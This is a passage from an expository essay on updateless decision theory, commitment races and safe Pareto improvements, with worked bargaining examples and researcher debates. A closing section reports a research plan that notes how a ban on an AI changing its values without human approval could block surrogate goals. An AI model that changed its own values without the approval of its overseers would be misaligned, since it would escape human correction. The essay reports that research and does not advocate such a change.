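Finally, the inequality assumes that others respond only to the agent's policy and not to its computation. Yudkowsky's exception covers an agent that perversely punishes learning, but a computation can be harmful without any such agent. In Dai's deadline problem, an agent that answers too late cannot refill the box by ignoring what it learned in the extra steps. Salespeople deliberately create a similar deadline when they make an offer that expires if the customer goes home to think about it.

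### Learning and keeping one's influence

Soto accepted that an updateless agent can learn, and conceded that his essay had perhaps been unfair in two places where it described such agents as scared of information. His concern was whether an agent should let its actions depend on a fact. An agent that does can respond in the best way to whatever it finds, but others who foresee this can choose what it will find, so it loses influence over them. Soto argued that no rule settles this choice for every set of beliefs, and that the agent must make it before knowing whom it will face.

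An extended demand game shows the trade-off. Suppose Strong may meet a rock that always writes $9, a rock that always writes $3, or a schemer who knows Strong's policy and demands as much as Strong will yield. The table shows what Strong gets.

| Strong's policy | Meets a $9 rock | Meets a $3 rock | Meets a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the best reply to the simulation | $1 | $7 | $1 |
| Write $5 whatever it shows | $0 | $5 | $5 |

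If Strong believes that 30 per cent of players are $9 rocks, 30 per cent are $3 rocks and 40 per cent are schemers, it expects $2.80 from replying to the simulation and $3.50 from the fixed demand. If it believes the shares are 40, 40 and 20 per cent, it expects $3.40 from replying and $3.00 from the fixed demand. Two equally capable agents with these different beliefs would therefore commit to different policies. If the second set of beliefs is correct, the agent with the first set will earn 40 cents less per game on average than it would by replying. Its commitment was reasonable given its beliefs, but it will keep losing that amount if the commitment doesn't allow it to correct them.

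For this reason, Soto expected updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments. They would get stuck with early beliefs, which he called trapped priors, and would more often fail to coordinate with one another.

Yudkowsky has argued that sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way to avoid such failures. Soto replied that intelligence is a good guide to success only when a task's difficulty stays fixed, as it does when you try to beat a human at Go. Becoming smarter doesn't help you beat a copy of yourself, because the copy improves whenever you do. He thought bargaining was similar, since smarter agents can find safer ways to reach an agreement but also better ways to get a slightly larger share. He granted that the first effect might outweigh the second, but said this was an extra assumption.

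### Ignoring observations but not calculations

One commenter on Soto's essay proposed a simpler rule, under which the agent stays updateless about what it observes but updates freely on what it calculates. The agent would then have no reason to avoid thinking clearly, and commitment races would end in a reasonable way. It could still cooperate in the kinds of Newcomb-like problems that the commenter thought were common in the real world.

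This agent loses in the earlier problems. It pays Omega when a coin decides the mugging but refuses when a digit of pi does. It takes both boxes in Drescher's problem and gets $1,000. In the role of Strong, it gives in to every schemer and gets $1. The commenter doubted that muggings with logical facts were common and preferred some losses to the "mess" of being updateless about logic. In some cases the agent might also protect itself by making a binding commitment or building another agent to act for it.

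Soto raised three objections:

- No sharp line separates facts about the world from facts of logic. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine's essay *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, though he was unsure that this would matter in practice.
- Other agents may not follow the same rule. An agent that updates on all its calculations does well only if others refrain from taking advantage of that, and he saw no strong reason to expect them all to.
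- The agent would have to make its protective commitments early, before it had thought enough to make good ones.

The commenter saw no vagueness in the line between observation and calculation, since an agent has starting beliefs and a channel for observations, and everything else it learns is calculation. The commenter also asked for a realistic bargaining case in which being updateless about logic helps, because the essay's cases seemed to show it leading to terrible decisions. The demand game is such a case in theory, if Weak can foresee what Strong will do, but how often real bargainers are in Weak's position is an open question.

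Demski's position in 2019 was between the two. He still thought it wise to be updateless about observations, but being updateless about logical facts did not seem to him to make sense. He was uncomfortable treating observations and logical facts so differently, and suspected that there should be no clean division between them. He wrote that one possible response was for an agent to learn to be updateless. It would learn to give the right answers in the problems that UDT gets right, rather than start from fixed beliefs and stick to them.

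### Are commitment races a mistake in reasoning?

In another thread under Soto's essay, a commenter argued that software should never be worse off for thinking about other agents. The commenter's program for Chicken first looks for a joint plan, such as flipping a fair coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver an average payoff of 2. If it finds instead that the other driver has committed to going straight, it goes straight, rather than swerving, often enough to make the other driver regret the commitment.

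With the payoffs used here, a driver who always goes straight gets 3 × (1 − p) if the program goes straight with probability p. This is less than 2 when p is above one third. When p is one third, the program gets about 0.67, compared with 1 for swerving.

Soto asked why anyone would accept that loss after learning that the other driver will go straight, unless they cared about fairness for its own sake or about what would have happened otherwise. The other driver could also adopt a higher-level policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness was too far from their own.

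The commenter replied that choosing a decision theory is a move in the game. If Alice chooses one that swerves whenever she works out that Bob will go straight, Bob should choose one that always goes straight and make this obvious to her. If Bob's payoff under her theory is instead highest when he plays his part in the outcome she considers fair, he should play it. Agents should therefore make themselves safe to think about, and think as much as they like about others. The commenter concluded that commitment races come from faulty reasoning that treats accurate information about other agents as dangerous.

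Soto answered that an agent is safe from all information only if it could never gain from being able to make commitments, and he was fairly sure that only a completely updateless agent meets that condition. Such an agent's behaviour depends on its starting beliefs, which may lead it to avoid thinking about rivals. To agree on a joint plan, agents must think about what the others will do, and each may expect to lose bargaining power by doing so. If they all start out confident that the others will cooperate, they will take that risk. Soto thought agents might well do so in practice, since many lines of thought seemed safe to explore, but he didn't think every set of starting beliefs would lead them to take the risk.

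The earlier illustration of agents that commit now or think first supports Soto on this point. Both agents underestimated the chance that the other would commit, so they collided even though neither miscalculated. The commenter is right that the pair had a better policy available, but to find it, each agent would have had to think first, which was the worse choice given its beliefs.

The commenter and Soto also meant different things by a trapped prior. For the commenter, it was a symptom of giving old beliefs too much weight when new evidence comes in, which a better learning method would fix. Soto's agent may learn well from whatever it examines, but its early beliefs imply that it should not let certain facts affect its actions.

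The commenter also argued that an updateless agent should do at least as well as one that updates, because it can adopt updating as its policy whenever that looks best. Soto agreed that such an agent does what looks best according to its starting beliefs, but denied that this makes it do well in the world. He thought it would help to include such doubts in the starting beliefs, but argued that those beliefs are always limited and fall far short of what the agent would need to know to commit itself to something forever.

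## Commitments that can be revised, from 2022

An agent might commit to demanding 60 per cent of a resource unless it finds that a rival has already made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, explains why this escape clause may not prevent incompatible commitments. Each side may leave the clause out because it expects a rival who sees it to demand more. If neither can check the other's commitment before making its own, both end up demanding 60 per cent. Several proposals since 2022 aim to let an agent correct its commitments without giving rivals a reason to provoke the corrections.

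### Thinking of something new

Awareness growth means thinking of a possibility one had not considered before, such as a board game rule that a player discovers halfway through. Ordinary learning only shifts probability between possibilities the agent already considers. If an agent is certain that either X or Y is true, the standard rule for updating on evidence will never move it towards a third possibility.

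In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) asked what an agent should do when it commits to a policy and then thinks of something that would have changed its choice. Their main example is a game of Chicken in which Alice sees a predictor's move before making hers. The predictor knows Alice's policy and makes the best reply to it. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash.

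If Alice's policy is to swerve whenever the predictor goes straight, the predictor goes straight and she gets −1. If her policy is to go straight whatever the predictor does, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. An updateless Alice therefore commits to going straight.

Suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and go straight whatever Alice's policy is. The label also covers a rival that has bound itself because of an idea of fairness she has never considered. Let p be the probability, before the game, that the predictor is crazy. Always going straight is worth −10p, and swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth −1, so Alice should choose to swerve if p is above one tenth. With the payoffs in the first Chicken table, where a crash is less bad, p would have to be above two thirds for swerving to be better.

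The difficult case is the one in which Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to going straight, certain that the predictor will swerve, and then sees it go straight. Only now does it occur to her that it may be crazy. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent does the following:

1. It lists the possibilities it is now aware of.
2. It gives them the probabilities that, by its present standards, it should have given them at the start.
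3. It finds the policy that looks best from that starting point, among those that fit what it has already done.
4. It follows that policy from then on.

If Alice's standard is to treat the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, going straight is worth −5, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues call this standard unrealistic and suggest that she might instead estimate how often evolution, or some similar process, would produce such predictors.

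The rebuilt prior leaves out the fact that the predictor went straight. Suppose it assigns crazy predictors a probability of only 5 per cent. Going straight then has an expected payoff of −0.5, compared with −1 for swerving, so Alice keeps going. She can work out that this predictor must be crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved. She crashes anyway, for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega after tails. An agent that took the predictor's move into account would swerve, so every normal predictor would go straight against it.

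### Provoking a discovery

A normal predictor can take advantage of an open-minded Alice. If it foresees that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, it goes straight. The table shows what she gets when she considers the two kinds of predictor equally likely.

| Alice | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to her old plan | 0 | −10 | −5 |
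| Rebuilds her prior | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues also define a more guarded rule, under which an agent revises its plan unless doing so would let a rival profit from provoking the discovery. In this game the guarded agent never revises, so it crashes into crazy predictors. They show that no rule can always be both best by the rebuilt prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the open-minded rule because, if Alice had known of both kinds of predictor from the start, she would have chosen the same policy and lost the same amount to normal predictors.

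Kokotajlo objected that this doesn't end the race to commit. An agent can commit to a strategy that others have never imagined, wait for them to notice it, and expect them to yield once they have rebuilt their priors. The defenders answered that a rival then gains only by making an agent aware of things that agent would have wanted to know at the outset. How much this helps depends on the probability the agent gives a newly imagined threat. In Alice's game, a threat doesn't change her choice if she gives it a probability below one tenth after rebuilding her prior. But if she gives equal weight to every kind of player she can think of, the first madman anyone suggests to her gets a probability of one half.

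An open-minded agent may also have reasons to close its mind. Macé and colleagues list three:

- Rebuilding priors may take more computation.
- The agent may fear acquiring beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse.
- Others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment.

The last reason could lead agents to race to become closed-minded. A rival who wants to know whether an open-minded agent will stand firm must predict how the agent would weigh ideas it has not yet had, which is harder than checking that a driver has no steering wheel.

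### Is there a prior to rebuild?

The open-minded rule requires an agent to judge what it should have believed before it saw any evidence, but lets it use everything it has since worked out. Kokotajlo doubted that evidence can be separated so cleanly from what the agent has worked out. For example, Omega's mugging might depend on a mathematical claim that the agent has never heard of, and the agent might learn the claim and its proof at the same moment. To apply the rule, the agent must decide what probability the claim would have deserved without the proof. There is no accepted way to do this.

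The defenders replied that every theory that needs probabilities for logical facts has this problem. That is a fair reply when comparing theories, but an agent can't use it to decide what to do. Macé and colleagues assume a method for setting priors and leave the logical case to later work.

One popular method, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between old probabilities fixed when an agent discovers a new possibility. If an agent gives X 75 per cent and Y 25 per cent, and then assigns 20 per cent to a new possibility, X falls to 60 and Y to 20. The method doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Some philosophers also argue that the discovery can be a reason to change the ratio between X and Y.

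An agent could instead set aside some probability from the start for possibilities it hasn't thought of. This might make it more cautious about committing. It would still have to decide what to do once it identified one of them.

### The same coin every week

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argued that an agent which never revises its prior cannot learn. In his version of the counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses one coin, which lands tails, and asks for $100 every week for ever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid the $100. By the agent's original prior, paying is worth $4,950 each week, so updateless decision theory still pays in the hundredth week. By then the agent has given up $10,000 for the sake of a world that it has known all along is not the real one. Demski expected readers to be even more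 doubtful about paying if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

He later conceded that this example persuades only people who already share the intuition, and preferred another. Imagine an agent whose prior gives a 50 per cent chance to being born in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on what they learn. If the lizards offer more than a mugging on Earth is worth, the agent refuses Omega even on Earth, where it can see that there are no lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what its world is like, but a broad prior contains many worlds like Lizard World, and an updateless agent never stops taking them into account.

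One reader replied that ordinary agents have the same problem, since somebody might believe that a god who never intervenes will reward them after death for not eating apples. Demski thought the problem was considerably worse for updateless agents. Another reader pointed out that worlds where a behaviour is rewarded may be balanced by worlds where it is punished. Demski accepted that he had overstated his case, but didn't expect everything to cancel out.

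His remedy, which he calls Eventual Learning, resembles policy selection. Let Pₜ be the agent's beliefs after updating on everything it has seen by week t. In week t the agent is updateless from the standpoint of P_f(t), where f(t) lags behind t but grows without limit. If the lag is 50 weeks, the agent pays Omega $100 a week for 50 weeks and then stops, having lost $5,000. On heads, Omega would have paid it $500,000. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would always pay, since its beliefs from 50 weeks earlier give each new toss even odds.

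Demski did not insist that every rational agent must learn this way. In bargaining, a rival who knows the length of the lag also knows how long a commitment must stand before the agent gives way to it, so the rival would still gain by committing early.

Demski also sketched a way to limit the payments without a lag, based on a suggestion from Garrabrant and Appel, in which the heads and tails branches bargain with each other. Suppose Omega will come only five times, the agent starts with $500, and the bargain maximises the product of the two branches' final amounts.

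| Times the agent pays | Money if heads | Money if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. Demski called the analysis hand-waving, and admitted that in a plain mugging the agent in the heads branch has nothing to offer the agent in the tails branch in return.

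The deeper disagreement is about whose prior an updateless agent should use. Demski compared people to the designers of an AI who know that one of two priors represents their beliefs but can't tell which. They would want the AI to find out. Slepnev objected that an updateless agent already does this, because it can choose the policy of finding out and then acting on the answer. For example, an AI might think people are equally likely to value only rainbows or only puppies. Making what they value is worth 100 if it's rainbows and 90 if it's puppies, and making the other is worth nothing. Finding out first is then worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

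Demski replied by describing hypotheses he calls nosy neighbours, which also assign value to what happens in worlds where they are false. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis values rainbows equally in both worlds, and the puppy hypothesis does the same for puppies. Always making rainbows is then worth 100 and finding out which hypothesis is true is still worth 95, so the agent ignores what it could learn. He thought such hypotheses were hard to exclude from a broad prior, even if most of them are nonsense.

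A commenter restated Soto's trade-off by saying that an agent has no general way to tell in advance which updates are safe, because a rival could punish it for learning which prior it endorses, just as it could for learning anything else. Demski answered that an agent could accept Omega's offer some of the time and keep part of both benefits. The commenter agreed, but said that the choice in each single case is still as sharp.

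### Commitments that depend on other commitments

An agent can make its commitment depend on what others commit to, as FairBot does, instead of revising it later. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023; first version April 2022) extended this idea to players with private information. Each player submits a device that reads the other devices, then determines both how to act and whether to reveal its owner's private information.

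Their example is a dispute over territory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the territory is worth 100, a war would cost each country 10, and Country 2 would win a war 80 per cent of the time if its army is strong and 20 per cent of the time if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the army is strong, and makes a single offer. A weak Country 2 would accept 10, and a strong one would accept 70. Offering 10 gives Country 1 an average of 82, while offering 70 gives it 30, so it offers 10. If the army is strong, there is a war, which is worth 10 to Country 1 and 70 to Country 2. Both would have preferred a split that gave 20 to Country 1 and 80 to Country 2.

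Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. If Country 1 makes a sneak attack on the weak point, it gains 5 and Country 2 loses 25, but if it attacks the other place, it loses 8. Without an inspection, Country 1 would lose 1.5 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would offer 70 to Country 2 and then attack, which would leave Country 2 with 45. A strong Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection and goes to war.

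A conditional device can be set to admit the inspectors only if the other side's device guarantees 80 and no attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices. Players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it without revealing their own private information. If a player submits an unexpected device, the others share their private information with each other but not with that player.

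Two devices that each reveal a secret only if the other does could wait for each other forever. In the first version of the theorem, each device looks for one exact partner. A second version uses programs that simulate one another, as the grounded FairBot does.

The players must be able to read each other's devices, and must not be able to fake a disclosure. Nobody can race in this model, because everyone submits a device at the same time without seeing the others. Real players could still race to publish first. As in other program games, devices that enforce different splits would punish each other.

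### A delay before commitments bind

*Boomerang*, a proposal that appeared by July 2023, deals with agents who commit at nearly the same time. It assumes a public commitment system that can establish when each commitment arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and until then the agent who made it may withdraw it. Agents submit their final decisions as hashes, codes that nobody can read but that anyone can later check against the decisions. An agent's decision may depend on another's only if the other commitment becomes binding first.

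In one example, Alice and Bob play Chicken with payoffs of 10 for going straight while the other swerves, −20 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −100 for a crash. The delay is one minute.

1. At one second, Alice commits to going straight. At two seconds Bob does the same, because news of Alice's commitment has not reached him.
2. Before the minute is up, Bob sends a hidden decision to withdraw if Alice doesn't.
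3. Alice sends a hidden decision to keep her commitment.
4. Her commitment binds first. Bob's then lapses, and he swerves.

A further rule lets both drivers do better. Bob can propose that they both stop, and promise to declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1. He then gets −1 instead of −20, and she gets 11 instead of 10. Alice can make her withdrawal conditional on Bob's promise, even though his promise binds later than hers.

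Without the hashes, Bob could announce early that he would never withdraw, and try to frighten Alice into giving way. For the same reason, anyone who learns a final decision before it binds can cancel that commitment. The proposal describes a loophole in which Bob tells everyone his decision and pays a trusted intermediary to encode it, so that nobody else can cancel the commitment.

The system deliberately leaves one race, which is to publish first. One commenter argued that a first mover would rather make an irrevocable commitment outside the system. Another replied that the first mover loses nothing by using the system, since her commitment binds before her rival can respond, and the option to withdraw helps only a second mover who committed without knowing about hers. That holds if the system's clock determines who moved first. An agent who fears coming second still has a reason to commit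 elsewhere, so outside commitments must be harder to make or carry less weight. According to the proposal, the hardest part is getting everyone to adopt such a system.

### Making conflict less costly

A safe Pareto improvement reduces the harm from the agents' disagreement without resolving it. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2021. Let p be the list of programs, one for each agent, that determine how they bargain. A safe Pareto improvement is a change f such that, for every p in some large set, every agent does at least as well under f(p) as under p. Since this must hold for every p in the set, the agents can agree to the change before they know how they will bargain, and without agreeing about what is fair.

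One way to do this is with a surrogate goal. Suppose a threatener demands 20 from Bob and will otherwise destroy his warehouse, which would cost Bob 100 and the threatener 10. Bob gives in 70 per cent of the time. He then starts to care about something that never mattered to him before, and gives in equally often to threats against it. If carrying out the new threat costs the threatener only 9, the threatener will prefer to make that one.

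| Threat against | Threatener's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse | 11 | 44 |
| The surrogate | 11.3 | 14 |

Bob's loss is measured by what he originally cared about. He concedes as often as before, so the threatener has no reason to demand more.

Agents can also renegotiate. Each keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash and both programs allow it, they accept a less destructive outcome. For instance, they might honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni describes a version from 2024 that leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded to the other's demand. In the earlier bargaining example, where A demanded 66.7 units and B 38.2, A would get at least 61.8 and B at least 33.3. Together they would lose at most 4.9 units instead of all 100.

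This guarantee can tempt agents to demand more. If A raised its demand to 90, its guaranteed minimum would still be 61.8, while B's would drop to 10. B will therefore want proof that A would have made the same demand if B had refused to take part. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence. A stricter condition is that A would have made the same demand if it had known beforehand that B would refuse. An agent that asks for 60 per cent whether or not its partner takes part, but would have asked for 50 had it expected a refusal, meets only the first condition. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter one is necessary.

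The 2024 result assumes that agents choose their commitments independently and that each can verify what the other's program would have done in response to other programs. Two agents might also insist on different safe improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni thinks that a surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making its other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first has nothing at stake in threats against the surrogate, so it may ask for too much. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, published a plan to study how AI developers might accidentally rule out such arrangements. For example, a strict ban on an AI changing its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if nobody were left to approve it. The Center also plans to test whether current AI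 models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues have found that the models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the demander doesn't gain by making it. This requires neither a delay nor a partner's program. If the demander's fair share is F and it demands D, the probability of acceptance must be slightly below F/D. The table applies this rule to splitting $10 when the agent considers an even split fair. In every row, the demander receives slightly less than $5 on average.

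| Demand | Agent accepts a little under | Agent averages about | If it always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% of the time | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $0.56 | $1 |

The agent loses at most about 86 cents on average compared with always giving in, and this maximum occurs when the demand is close to $7. Yudkowsky added that he would not look for ways to harm the other side in return.

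In the bargaining example, B thinks 61.8 units is a fair share for A, but A demands 66.7. B accepts a little under 92.7 per cent of the time, so A averages slightly less than 61.8. Together they lose about 7.3 units on average, instead of the 100 they would lose if neither ever gave way. If B makes the demand instead, A must account for B valuing units at their square root. A thinks 33.3 units is a fair share for B. That share is worth 5.77 to B, and the 38.2 units B demands are worth 6.18, so A accepts a little under 93.4 per cent of the time.

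This works only if A believes that B will sometimes refuse. A can't tell from a single meeting whether B refuses 7 per cent of the time or never, so A must either read B's program or know its record over many deals. B must also turn down 33.3 units some of the time, which Kokotajlo's consequentialists would not do. Against a rival that will never adapt, such as a $9 rock, the refusals only cost the agent money.

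Renegotiation would serve B better here. It gives A its 61.8 and B a guaranteed 33.3, and it destroys 4.9 units instead of an average of 7.3. But it requires A to run a compatible program too, while B can refuse without A's cooperation.
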